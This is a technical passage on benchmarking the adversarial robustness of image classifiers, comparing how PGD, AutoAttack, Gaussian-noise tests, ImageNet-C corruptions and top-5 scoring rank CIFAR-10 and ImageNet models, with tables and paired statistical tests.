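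The cross-entropy scores come from Auto-PGD, so 0.17 is not the exact correlation for plain PGD. Plain PGD's correlation would probably have been no higher, since it was weaker than Auto-PGD on most models and also failed on the model by Pang.

Readers at the time had only the accuracies that the original papers reported, which came from various attacks and sometimes from a subset of the test images. Those accuracies have a rank correlation of 0.38 with the accuracies under AutoAttack. By reported accuracy, the model by Zhang and Xu ranked first, one of the models by Wang and Zhang second, and the strongest model under AutoAttack third.

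### ImageNet models in 2026

In recent ImageNet data, by contrast, PGD and AutoAttack rank models almost identically. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists accuracy under 100-step PGD and AutoAttack for 17 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, all tested on the same 1,000 images with the same perturbation budget of 4/255. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.994. PGD-100 scores are higher than AutoAttack scores by 3.0 points on average, with differences ranging from 1.1 to 6.0 points. That variation is small compared with the spread in AutoAttack accuracy across the models, from 38.8% to 61.4%.

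The paper also gives both scores for the four models at the centre of its experiments, whose results come from a benchmark called ARES. Adding them makes 21 models and 210 pairs, of which five change order and one ties under AutoAttack. The rank correlation is still about 0.99. These are the five reversed pairs, with the model that AutoAttack prefers listed first:

| Pair | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
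|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 and WRN-50-2 (Chen2024) | 46.0% and 48.4% | 43.1% and 42.4% |
| XCiT-S12 and ResNet-101 (ARES) | 46.0% and 46.5% | 43.1% and 42.2% |
| ViT-B-ConvStem and Swin-L (RodriguezMunoz2024) | 57.9% and 58.9% | 56.0% and 55.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L-ConvStem and ConvNeXt-L (ARES) | 61.6% and 61.7% | 60.5% and 60.1% |
| Swin-L (ARES) and Swin-L (Xu2024) | 63.9% and 64.4% | 62.3% and 61.4% |

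The last pair holds the top two places, so which of the 21 models ranks first depends on the attack. A rank correlation gives a swap at the top of the list the same weight as one at the bottom, so even a value of 0.99 doesn't guarantee that the same model ranks first under both attacks.

### Testing a reversal against sampling error

No AutoAttack lead in the table exceeds nine images out of 1,000. Whether such a lead would hold on other photographs depends on how often the two models disagree.

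Error bars are usually computed for each model separately. *Safety Game* (2025), a paper on language models, uses the standard formula √(p(1 − p)/N) for the standard error of an accuracy p on N items, and takes 1.96 standard errors either way as a 95% interval. This gives a margin of 3.1 points for both XCiT-S12, at 43.1%, and the WideResNet (WRN-50-2), at 42.4%. If the two models had been tested on different images, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of 2.2 points.

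But both models saw the same images, which makes the comparison more precise, as in a noise test. Images on which both models succeed or both fail don't affect the difference at all. If b is the number of images on which only model A survives the attack, and c the number on which only model B does, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/N and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}\,}.$$

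Suppose model A scores 45% and model B 42% on the same 1,000 images, with 65 images that only A classifies correctly (b) and 35 that only B does (c). The models' separate 95% intervals overlap widely, and the 3-point lead is only about 1.4 times the unpaired standard error of 2.2 points. But the paired standard error is 1.0 point, so the lead is three standard errors. McNemar's test gives the probability that a fair coin would split the 100 disagreements at least as unevenly as 65 to 35, which is less than 1%.

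Pairing helps most when models fail on the same images, and robust classifiers largely do. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, compared which CIFAR-10 images survive AutoAttack on 16 normally trained robust models and found an average Kendall's τ of 0.82 between two models. Much of this agreement reflects the images' general difficulty, since a baseline based on their difficulty without an attack reached 0.79.

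*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), which compares text classifiers, shows both the benefit and a pitfall of McNemar's test. Two language models had overlapping confidence intervals on 546 cases, but one was right on 17 cases that the other got wrong, and the reverse happened on only 6. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.035. This was one of four such comparisons, and correcting for that raised the p-value to 0.104. The 21 ImageNet models allow 210 pairwise comparisons, so a few differences would appear significant by chance.

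The published totals for the five reversed pairs don't include b and c, but we can judge the leads without them. A lead of nine images is significant at the 5% level only if the two models disagree on at most 17 images. A lead of seven allows at most nine disagreements, and a lead of four or five can't be significant. Two separately trained networks are unlikely to disagree on so few of 1,000 images, so none of the five AutoAttack leads is good evidence that the preferred model is more robust on ImageNet photographs in general.

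There is better evidence that PGD overestimates the robustness of some of these models more than others. The WideResNet classifies 60 fewer images correctly under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, while XCiT-S12 classifies only 29 fewer. The difference between these drops is 31 images. If AutoAttack succeeds on every image where PGD did, at most 89 images can contribute to that difference, so its standard error is at most 9.4 images, less than a third of the difference. The WideResNet is an extreme case picked from a longer list, but its drop is also twice the average for the 17 models. PGD probably overestimates its robustness by more than usual, although its true rank relative to XCiT-S12 remains uncertain.

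The reversals in the 2020 table are much too large to be sampling error. Under AutoAttack, Carmon's model leads the four models that ranked above it under cross-entropy by at least 22 points. With 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference between two models is at most 0.7 points, even if their accuracies are treated as independent.

### A reversal among training methods

Adversarially trained models can also change places for reasons other than chance. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with more than 20 methods, most of them forms of fast adversarial training. These methods save time by using a single gradient step to perturb each training image instead of several. Pan and Yao trained three networks per method and tested them with PGD and AutoAttack at ε = 8/255:

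| Training method | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIET (fast) | 55.97% | 49.99% | 5.98 |
| FGSM-UAP (fast) | 55.77% | 49.44% | 6.33 |
| NuAT (fast) | 54.63% | 50.10% | 4.53 |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 54.17% | 50.49% | 3.68 |
| FGSM-RS (fast) | 48.27% | 43.09% | 5.18 |
| PGD training | 46.31% | 44.33% | 1.98 |

The rank correlation between PGD-50 and AutoAttack is 0.90 for the 19 methods compared here, including those in the table. PGD training with weight averaging, which averages the network's weights over the course of training, ranks first under AutoAttack but eighth under PGD-50, behind seven fast training methods. Whether fast training matches the robustness of slower PGD training therefore depends on which attack is used.

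Variation between training runs doesn't explain the change in ranking. LIET leads weight-averaged PGD training by 1.80 points under PGD-50 and trails it by 0.50 under AutoAttack, and both differences have a standard error of about 0.15 points or less across runs. All the runs use the same test images, so the standard error doesn't measure how well weight-averaged PGD training's 0.50-point lead would hold up on new photographs. PGD-50 overestimates robustness relative to AutoAttack by 2.30 points more for LIET than for weight-averaged PGD training, which is too large a difference for either training variation or the choice of test images to explain.

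Another method in the benchmark, ELLE, shows how an average can hide a failed run. Its mean accuracy is 47.19% under PGD-50 and 32.46% under AutoAttack, with standard deviations of 8.82 and 25.27 points. If two of its three runs had similar results, the third would have scored about 37% under PGD-50 and only about 3% under AutoAttack.

Such a collapse, called catastrophic overfitting, is a known risk of fast adversarial training. The network suddenly loses almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the single-step attack used in its training. Pan followed one network through this change. Its robust accuracy rose to 86% under three-step PGD, while ten-step PGD was already succeeding on most images. Ranking by three-step PGD would therefore have placed the collapsed version of the network above the healthy one.

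In Pan's tests, longer PGD attacks ranked the networks in the right order but understated the gap between them. Two collapsed networks kept about 25% accuracy under PGD-50 and 7.5% under AutoAttack, compared with about 55% and 51% for healthy networks trained in the same way. PGD overestimated the accuracy of the collapsed networks by about 17 points and that of the healthy ones by 4. If a weaker training method had produced a healthy network with 20% accuracy under PGD-50 and 16% under AutoAttack, that network would have ranked below the collapsed ones under PGD but above them under AutoAttack.

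### A survey of 326 models

All the models in these comparisons came from work on robustness. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 public ImageNet models, most of which had no adversarial training. They scored each model on nine qualities, including clean accuracy, robustness to attacks, robustness to ImageNet-C corruptions, calibration and size. They also compared matched groups, such as standard and adversarially trained versions of the same networks, to see how design choices affect these scores.

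Their attack score combines FGSM and ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255. If A is a model's clean accuracy and A_FGSM and A_PGD are its accuracies under the two attacks, the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{A_{\text{FGSM}}}{A}\cdot\frac{A_{\text{PGD}}}{A}}.$$

This score is the geometric mean of two relative accuracies, so a weak attack can raise it. A model that keeps 36% of its clean accuracy under FGSM and 1% under PGD scores 6%, although an attacker who can choose between the two would leave it with at most 1%. The printed formula for PGD also uses steps of size ε and omits the projection, so readers can't tell what step size the experiments used.

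Hesse and colleagues then repeated the analysis with AutoAttack. Each cell in the table gives the average for the standard models, followed by the average for the alternative:

| Alternative to standard training | FGSM–PGD score | Relative accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (11 models) | 0.12, 0.52 | 0.04, 0.68 |
| A1, a recipe with 600 passes through the data (19 models) | 0.12, 0.47 | 0.03, 0.05 |
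| Self-supervised training, then fine-tuning (25 models) | 0.16, 0.24 | 0.07, 0.07 |
| Semi-supervised training (13 models) | 0.13, 0.20 | 0.04, 0.04 |

The A1 recipe involves no attacks, but its FGSM–PGD score of 0.47 is almost as good as that of adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the A1 models keep only 5% of their clean accuracy, so most of that score must come from FGSM and PGD failing to find adversarial examples that exist. This makes it doubtful that the recipe moves the decision boundaries farther from the images, as Hesse and colleagues suggest.

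The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.64 across all 326 models. The budgets probably differed as well as the attacks, so the choice of attack may not explain all of the disagreement. The adversarially trained models score higher under AutoAttack than under FGSM and PGD, which would be very surprising at equal budgets. One of them, a small vision transformer, has an AutoAttack accuracy of about 48% after conversion from relative accuracy, close to the 49.5% that the ImageNet study above reports for what appears to be the same model at 4/255, RobustBench's usual ImageNet budget. A smaller budget would only strengthen the case against the A1 models, since robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows.

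The correlation also depends on how many models have no real robustness. Under AutoAttack, the average score falls to 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so much of the ranking depends on differences between models that fail on almost every image. Hesse and colleagues give this drop as one reason for preferring FGSM and PGD, and they note that nearly all their other conclusions are the same under both protocols. A test that almost every model fails can't separate them, but a weaker attack is a poor solution because the differences it shows may come from the attack's own failures. Running the strong attack with a smaller perturbation budget would spread out the scores without that problem.

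### Why leaderboard models agree so well

Ordinary adversarial training produces models whose gradients PGD can use. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) compared PGD, AutoAttack and its own new attack on the model by Mądry and colleagues and on one trained with TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training. It calls the three attacks equivalent on these models and attributes this to the absence of gradient masking. That slightly overstates the similarity, since in Croce and Hein's tests AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of a TRADES model to 53.08%, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered it only to 55.28%. But when PGD overestimates every model's robustness by a similar 1 to 3 points, the ranking hardly changes.

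Selection also raises the agreement. The 17 ImageNet models come from the 24 with the highest AutoAttack accuracy on the leaderboard. A model with an excellent PGD score and a poor AutoAttack score could never have been among them. The 2020 table shows how much this matters:

| Models chosen from the 2020 table | Rank correlation, cross-entropy and all four attacks |
|---|---|
| All 25 | 0.17 |
| Ten best under all four attacks | 0.99 |
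| Ten best under cross-entropy alone | −0.55 |

Among the ten best models under AutoAttack, one neighbouring pair changes places, and the two models differ by only 13 of 10,000 images. Among the ten best under cross-entropy, the order is closer to the reverse of AutoAttack's than to a match. The correlation of 0.994 for leaderboard models is therefore weak evidence about a new defence that has not yet been tested with AutoAttack. RobustBench's entry rules narrow the sample further by excluding several kinds of defence that make gradients hard to use.

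Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that PGD and AutoAttack agree either. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained a large CIFAR-10 network with MART, another variant of adversarial training, and extra unlabelled data. The network's accuracy was 71.08% under 20-step PGD and 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks. The paper's leading model on RobustBench, which has the same architecture and also used extra data, scores 65.88% under AutoAttack. A reader who compared this 65.88% with the MART network's 71.08% under PGD would wrongly conclude that the MART network is more robust.

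### Choosing which attacks to run

PGD is good enough for a rough ranking of models that come from similar, well-tested forms of adversarial training and are several points apart. It can also reduce the number of AutoAttack runs that a tester needs to find the best of many models. This works if the tester counts an image as robust only when it survives both attacks, because the combined score can then never exceed the PGD score. The steps are:

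1. Run PGD on every model and sort the models from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Run AutoAttack on the models in that order and record the best combined score so far.
3. Stop when the next model's PGD score is below that best score, since no remaining model can beat it.

For the 21 ImageNet models, this procedure would have taken two AutoAttack runs. The models with the two highest PGD scores, 64.4% and 63.9%, fall to 61.4% and 62.3% under AutoAttack, and the next PGD score is 61.7%, which is already below 62.3%. The 2020 table, with cross-entropy in place of PGD, would have taken six runs out of 25, because the procedure has to test the four misleading models first. The procedure finds the model that scores highest under the attacks used, which isn't necessarily the most robust model.

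If one model has a new loss, layer or training method, the tester should run the full AutoAttack on every model in the comparison and apply the gradient-masking checks to the new one. A PGD test with a logit-based loss and several targets is a useful first step, since it would have exposed all four misleading models in the 2020 table. But AutoAttack can fail, as it did on the random ensemble by Boytsov and colleagues, so a new defence also needs an adaptive attack before testers can rely much on its rank. Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks on RobustBench entries partly because new defences could become adapted to AutoAttack.

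When models score within a point or two of each other, the tester should save the result for every image and run a paired test, correcting for multiple comparisons if there are several. If two models disagree on 10% of images, the paired standard error is 1.0 point on 1,000 images, 0.45 points on the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, and 0.32 points on the full CIFAR-10 test set. At that rate of disagreement, it would take almost 8,000 images for a lead of 0.7 points, like that of XCiT-S12 over the WideResNet, to reach 1.96 standard errors.

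## When noise tests and attacks rank models differently

If PGD and AutoAttack rank two models differently, at least one of the attacks has missed errors. A noise test and an attack can rank models differently even when both results are correct, as in the two-pixel example. Linear classifiers show exactly how this happens.

### A reversal between two linear classifiers

Suppose again that a linear classifier is right about an image as long as its score, w·x + b, is positive. Gaussian noise changes the score by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The most harmful ℓ∞ perturbation moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, for a total drop of ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

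In this example, a plain grey image has 3,072 values, all equal to 0.5. A "one-value" classifier subtracts 0.3 from the first value, x₁, and ignores the rest. A "brightness" classifier multiplies every value by 0.01, adds the results and subtracts 15.16. Both give the image a score of 0.2.

| | One-value classifier | Brightness classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖₂ | 1 | 0.554 |
| ‖w‖₁ | 1 | 30.72 |
| Standard deviation of the score in noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.055 |
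| Error rate in that noise | 2.3% | 0.015% |
| Largest drop in score at ε = 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.964 |
| Result of the attack | Still correct | Wrong |

The brightness classifier makes about 150 times fewer errors in noise than the one-value classifier, but an attacker can defeat it by darkening every value by 0.0065, less than two of the 256 levels in an image file. To defeat the one-value classifier, the attacker must change its one value by 0.2.

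For a single image and linear classifiers, an ℓ2 attack and a noise test always agree on which classifier is more robust. The attack lowers the score by at most ε‖w‖₂, and the effect of the noise also scales with ‖w‖₂. The nearest error is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.20 for the one-value classifier and 0.36 for the brightness classifier, so an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.3 succeeds only against the first.

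Even this agreement can fail over a whole test set. If every image is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.2 from a linear model's boundary, on the correct side, the model scores 97.7% in noise at σ = 0.1 and 0% under an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.25. Another model has 90% of images 0.5 from the boundary and the other 10% equally far on the wrong side, so it scores 90% on both tests. A correctly classified image within ε of the boundary counts as a failure under attack, but it still adds to noise accuracy in proportion to how often the model classifies it correctly in noise.

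### Why more inputs widen the gap

With random noise, some pixel changes raise the score and others lower it, so they mostly cancel. If n pixel values have equal weights, the typical total change grows only with √n. An ℓ∞ attacker chooses the direction of every change, so none cancel and the total grows with n.

The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ captures the difference. It is 1 if only one weight is non-zero and reaches its maximum of √n if all weights have the same size. That maximum is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 by 224 ImageNet image. Measured in standard deviations of the noisy score, the attack's effect is

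$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1}{\sigma\,\|w\|_2}.$$

For a linear classifier with weights w, the largest score change an L∞ attack can cause, divided by the standard deviation of the change Gaussian noise causes, is ε‖w‖₁/(σ‖w‖₂). With ε = 8/255 and σ = 0.1, this ratio is 0.31 for a classifier with one nonzero weight and 17 for a CIFAR-10 classifier with equal weights. On ImageNet, with ε = 4/255 and the same σ, it can reach 61.

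Noise accuracy can therefore be a very poor measure of ℓ∞ robustness. A one-weight classifier can withstand the CIFAR-10 attack on an image even if it misclassifies 37% of the noisy copies. An equal-weight classifier withstands it only if its error rate in unclipped noise is below 10⁻⁶⁷, which is too low for any noise test to measure.

### Training on noise and training on attacks

Networks are not linear, but a similar split appears when researchers train them for one test or the other. Ford and colleagues tested the distance formula on three kinds of CIFAR-10 network: ordinary, adversarially trained, and trained on images with Gaussian noise.

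On average, noise training and adversarial training both increased the noise level needed to cause a 1% error rate and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training raised the noise level more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. In separate PGD tests, noise training also improved robustness, though less than adversarial training.

Ford and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities. Shot noise is random noise that is stronger in brighter areas, and the average over all corruptions leaves out Gaussian noise:

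| Training | Shot noise | Fog | Low contrast | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.3% | 90.4% | 92.2% | 76.3% |
| Adversarial | 82.8% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 80.9% |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 91.8% | 71.5% | 58.9% | 81.2% |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.4 | 84.6% | 51.8% | 41.5% | 74.7% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under shot noise by 23.5 points, although the network was not trained on random noise of this kind. The first noise-trained network scored another 9 points higher. A noise test alone would therefore rank it above the adversarially trained network, and PGD alone would reverse the order.

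Training with noise doesn't remove all errors on noisy images. A network that Ford and colleagues trained with noise at σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### Noise and AutoAttack on the same models

Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, report Gaussian noise and AutoAttack results for ten CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture. The table shows six of them. The budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255, or about 0.5, for ℓ2. MSD and MNG-AC, the paper's own method, both train against attacks in several norms:

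| Training | Clean | Gaussian noise | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | AutoAttack, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 89.4% | 88.5% | 28.8% | 65.8% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 84.6% | 44.9% | 55.1% |
| TRADES, ℓ∞ | 84.7% | 82.4% | 48.9% | 57.8% |
| Adversarial, ℓ1 | 93.3% | 81.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MSD | 82.7% | 80.7% | 43.5% | 63.1% |
| MNG-AC | 81.7% | 79.9% | 41.4% | 65.2% |

The model trained against ℓ2 attacks beats the TRADES model by 6 points in noise but trails it by 20 points under the ℓ∞ attack. Both gaps are many times larger than the variation between training runs. The ℓ2-trained model leads under the ℓ2 attack, as it does in noise.

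Across all ten models, the rank correlation between noise accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy is 0.21 for ℓ∞ and 0.37 for ℓ2. We would expect closer agreement for ℓ2 based on the linear example, but with only ten models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

Clean accuracy predicts the models' order in noise much better. Leaving out the ℓ1-trained model, the remaining nine rank the same on clean and noisy images except for one pair of neighbours. Their rank correlation is 0.98, though it would fall to 0.88 with the clean accuracies in the paper's appendix, which differ for some models. The noise was apparently mild, since it lowered each of the nine models' accuracy by only 1 to 2.3 points. Madaan and colleagues don't state its σ, and they list it among their ℓ2 attacks.

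Ranking models by accuracy under mild noise may mostly reproduce their ranking by clean accuracy. This puts adversarially trained models at a disadvantage, because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy while improving robustness. A tester can detect the problem by comparing clean accuracy with noise accuracy, and can avoid it by using stronger noise.

### The MNIST exception

On MNIST, adversarial training made a network less accurate in noise. Ford and colleagues tested the adversarially trained network released by Mądry and colleagues, which resists small ℓ∞ perturbations well. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it scored 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. In pepper noise, which turns random pixels black, it scored 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. Clean accuracy explains almost none of these gaps, since the two networks scored 98.4% and 99.2% without noise.

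The probable cause is that the network rounds each pixel value to 0 or 1, which removes small perturbations. This works on MNIST because most of its pixels are almost fully black or white. Ford and colleagues cite earlier work that found signs of this rounding in the same network.

Suppose the network rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, with a threshold of 0.5. An attacker with a budget of 0.3, the usual one for MNIST, can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, and rounding restores it to 0. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 has no such limit and pushes a black pixel above 0.5 about 4.8% of the time. If all 784 pixels of an image were fully black or white, about 37 would cross the threshold. Rounding would then change each of these from grey to the opposite of its original colour.

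A network that rounds its inputs is far from linear, so the distance formula for noise doesn't apply to it. Its robustness to ℓ∞ attacks is real but depends on the perturbation staying below a fixed size at every pixel.

### Noise as a screen for failed defences

A noise test doesn't use gradients, so a defence can't raise its noise accuracy by making gradients useless. Ford and colleagues ran noise tests on several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already shown to rely on gradient masking. Most of these defences alter the image before classification, for example by compressing it as a JPEG, reducing the number of colour levels, moving pixels or randomly resizing it. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues argue that the designers could have found the problem with such a test, and that researchers should be highly sceptical of defences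 that resist attacks but not other changes to the images.

Failing the noise test is a useful warning sign, because the test takes little compute and most real gains in robustness to attacks have come with better accuracy on noisy images. But a defence that fails it isn't necessarily broken. Most noisy images lie far outside the small region that an attack searches, so a defence could in principle remove every error from that region without removing any farther out. The MNIST network, for example, has real robustness to attacks but does worse on noisy images than an ordinary network.

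Testing with weak noise can also lead a tester to reject a good defence. In the weak uniform noise that Zhang and colleagues used, the ordinary ResNet-18 classified more test images correctly than its adversarially trained version. A tester who required an improvement in that noise would have rejected the adversarially trained model, although it was the only one of the two with any robustness to AutoAttack.

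Passing the noise test proves even less. The ℓ1-trained model of Madaan and colleagues scores 82.7% on CIFAR-10-C shot noise. Ford and colleagues tested an ordinary network of the same architecture, which scores 59.3%, and an adversarially trained network, which scores 82.8%. The ℓ1-trained model would therefore probably pass, yet AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 0.0% at both budgets.

The model also shows signs of gradient masking in ℓ1, the norm it was trained for. An ℓ1 version of PGD left 93.9% accuracy, slightly above the clean accuracy of 93.3%, while an attack that adds random salt-and-pepper noise left 80.7%. On the model trained against ℓ∞ attacks, PGD left 26.4% and the salt-and-pepper attack left 71.5%. A random attack should not reduce accuracy by 13 points more than a working gradient attack, so the first model's apparent robustness to ℓ1 attacks is doubtful too.

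A tester can therefore use noise to decide how suspicious to be of a defence, but not to accept or reject it. If a defence gains 40 points under PGD and nothing in strong noise, the next step is to run the gradient-masking checks and an adaptive attack. Both are still needed if the defence also gains in noise.

### Gaussian noise is not the average corruption

Many papers report an average over ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C instead of accuracy under Gaussian noise. Only three of the 15 standard corruptions are types of noise, so a model can improve greatly on noise and still get a worse average.

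Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C results include such a case. Training with Gaussian noise of σ up to 0.4 raised accuracy on shot noise by 25 points over the ordinary network, but lowered it by 39 points on fog and 51 points on low contrast. Average accuracy fell from 76.3% to 74.7%. Adversarial training had the same side effect to a lesser degree. At the highest severity of the contrast corruption, the ordinary network scored 85.7%, the adversarially trained one 55.3%, and the two noise-trained ones less than 20%.

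Madaan and colleagues also tested seven models on all 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions. The ℓ1-trained model tied for the best average accuracy, at 83.4%, but had the lowest accuracy under Gaussian noise, at 80.0%. A column labelled "Gaussian" could refer to noise or blur, since some versions of the benchmark include both.

On ImageNet, adversarial training often lowers the average. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for ten epochs with ten-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. They also tested a variant that adds extra labels for the perturbation during training. Converted from error rates to accuracy, their results are:

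| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C average | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 41.9% | 5.9% |
| Adversarial | 67.8% | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Adversarial with extra labels | 73.3% | 33.6% | 67.3% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by 24 points under PGD and lowered it by 13 on corrupted images, so the two tests rank the first two models in opposite orders. Most of the 13-point drop may reflect a general loss of accuracy, since clean accuracy also fell by 11 points. The table averages over all 15 corruptions, so it doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 results for noise.

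The 67.3% PGD accuracy in the last row is hard to believe. It is higher than the AutoAttack accuracy of any of the 21 ImageNet models in the previous section, even though those models faced only about half the perturbation budget. PGD has probably missed many errors. The ImageNet-C average can't confirm or rule this out, because both this model and the plain adversarially trained one have a lower average than the ordinary model.

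The effect also depends on the network's design. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust ART* that adversarial training lowered ImageNet-C accuracy for convolutional networks such as ResNets but raised it slightly for vision transformers. When they used a different adversarial training scheme and a better training recipe, one transformer's ImageNet-C score rose from 41.5 to 48.5, while its clean accuracy fell only from 75.1% to 74.7%. Its robustness to the largest attacks stayed close to zero because the perturbations used in training were limited to 0.5/255. A model can therefore improve on corrupted images without becoming robust to large adversarial perturbations.

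Tang and colleagues also trained 49 architectures without adversarial training, keeping most of the training settings the same. The five best under AutoAttack were all transformers, and the five best on ImageNet-C were all convolutional networks. The split was this complete partly because the shared training recipe suited the transformers poorly. The transformer just mentioned scored only 30.0 on ImageNet-C with that recipe, but 41.5 with the better one, even without adversarial training. A ResNet-50 scored 41.4.

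### Correlations across many models

Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to ImageNet-C corruptions across their 326 models. The p-value was 0.84, which with so many models implies a rank correlation of about 0.01, positive or negative. When they repeated the analysis on a much smaller pool, chosen to resemble the models in an earlier study, the correlation was 0.65 and highly significant.

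The correlation between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks was negative for convolutional networks and positive for transformers. Among convolutional networks, it was negative only for those trained on the standard ImageNet dataset, not for those trained on a larger version. The two kinds of robustness can therefore be related within each group even when the correlation across all models is near zero.

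The A1 training recipe and two shorter versions of it may also have distorted the result. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 models trained with each version, so these recipes could account for up to 57 of the 326 models. The A1 models score well under FGSM and PGD but very poorly under AutoAttack. On ImageNet-C, they keep only 6% of their clean accuracy, classifying about 5% of corrupted images correctly. Even AlexNet classifies 11% correctly under Gaussian noise alone. Such a low score for models with 80% clean accuracy could come from an error in the test. It would also lower the correlation, because the same models have high attack scores.

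The 11 matched pairs of ordinary and adversarially trained models give a clearer comparison. Adversarial training greatly raised relative accuracy under AutoAttack, but relative accuracy on corrupted images changed only from 66% to 62%, not a significant difference. Since clean accuracy also fell, from 82% to 74%, the adversarially trained models classified roughly 46% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 54% for the ordinary ones.

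These correlations are for ImageNet-C as a whole, so they can't show whether accuracy under Gaussian noise is related to robustness to attacks. Testing that would require Gaussian noise accuracy at stated values of σ for models also evaluated with AutoAttack.

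## Scoring by top-1 or top-5 accuracy

Every score so far has been a top-1 accuracy. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the true class has one of the five highest logits. For unmodified images, it can be computed from the same logits as top-1 accuracy. It is harder to measure under attack, because an attack designed to move the true class out of first place may leave it in second, which still counts as correct.

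### Three figures with one name

"Top-5 accuracy under attack" can refer to any of these:

1. Rescored top-5 accuracy. The tester runs an ordinary top-1 attack, keeps the perturbed images and counts those whose true class is still among the five highest logits.
2. Accuracy under a top-5 attack, which succeeds only when the true class leaves the top five.
3. Certified top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which a proof rules out any perturbation within the budget that removes the true class from the top five.

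Let W₅ be the true worst-case figure, the share of images whose true class stays in the top five under every allowed perturbation. For the same model, images and budget, the order is

$$\text{certified} \;\le\; W_5 \;\le\; \text{top-5 attack} \;\le\; \text{rescored}.$$

The first inequality holds because a valid proof covers only images that count towards W₅. The second holds because an image that counts towards W₅ keeps its true class in the top five whatever the attack does within the budget, so it also counts as correct under the top-5 attack. For the same reason, rescored accuracy is at least W₅.

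The last inequality can reverse if the top-5 attack is weak and misses images whose true label the top-1 attack happens to push out of the top five. To prevent this, the tester can add the top-1 attack's images to the top-5 attack's candidates and count an image as correct only if its true label stays in the top five under both attacks. Every image that fails the rescoring then also fails the top-5 test.

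### What a top-1 attack does to the ranking

Suppose a photograph shows a beagle, and the classifier gives high logits to several other hounds. The table shows the logits before an attack, after a successful top-1 attack and after a successful top-5 attack:

| Class | Original | After top-1 attack | After top-5 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle (true class) | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| English foxhound | 9 | 10 | 8 |
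| Walker hound | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Basset | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Bluetick | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Bloodhound | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Teapot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank of the true class | 1st | 2nd | 6th |

For an image of a beagle, a top-1 attack must make one other class score higher than "beagle". If only one does, "beagle" ranks second, so the attack succeeds under top-1 scoring but the model is still correct under top-5 scoring. A top-5 attack must make five other classes score higher than "beagle" at once.

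The difficulty of each task depends on a margin. Let z_y be the true class's logit and z₍ₖ₎ the k-th highest logit among the wrong classes. The top-k margin is

$$m_k = z_y - z_{(k)},$$

and, ties aside, the true class is in the top k exactly when m_k is positive. In the original image, m₁ is 1 and m₅ is 6. After the top-1 attack m₁ is −1, but m₅ has only fallen to 5.

### Where the true class ends up

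The true class's final rank depends heavily on the attack. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet images that it classified correctly, and recorded the rank of the true class afterwards. The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack searches for a small perturbation, and the table includes a short and a long version of that search. MI-FGSM is a relative of PGD that uses momentum:

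| Top-1 attack | Success at top-1 | True class still in top 5 | Average rank of true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, 30 iterations per search step | 99.9% | 50.5% | 20.4 |
| C&W, 1,000 iterations per search step | 100% | 87.0% | 2.6 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 100% | 6.7% | 306.5 |
| MI-FGSM, 10 steps | 99.9% | 1.9% | 404.4 |

All four attacks reduce the network's top-1 accuracy to nearly zero, but its rescored top-5 accuracy on the same images ranges from 1.9% to 87.0%. The longer C&W search finds smaller perturbations, which makes it the better attack by C&W's own standard, but its images appear far less harmful when scored by top-5 accuracy.

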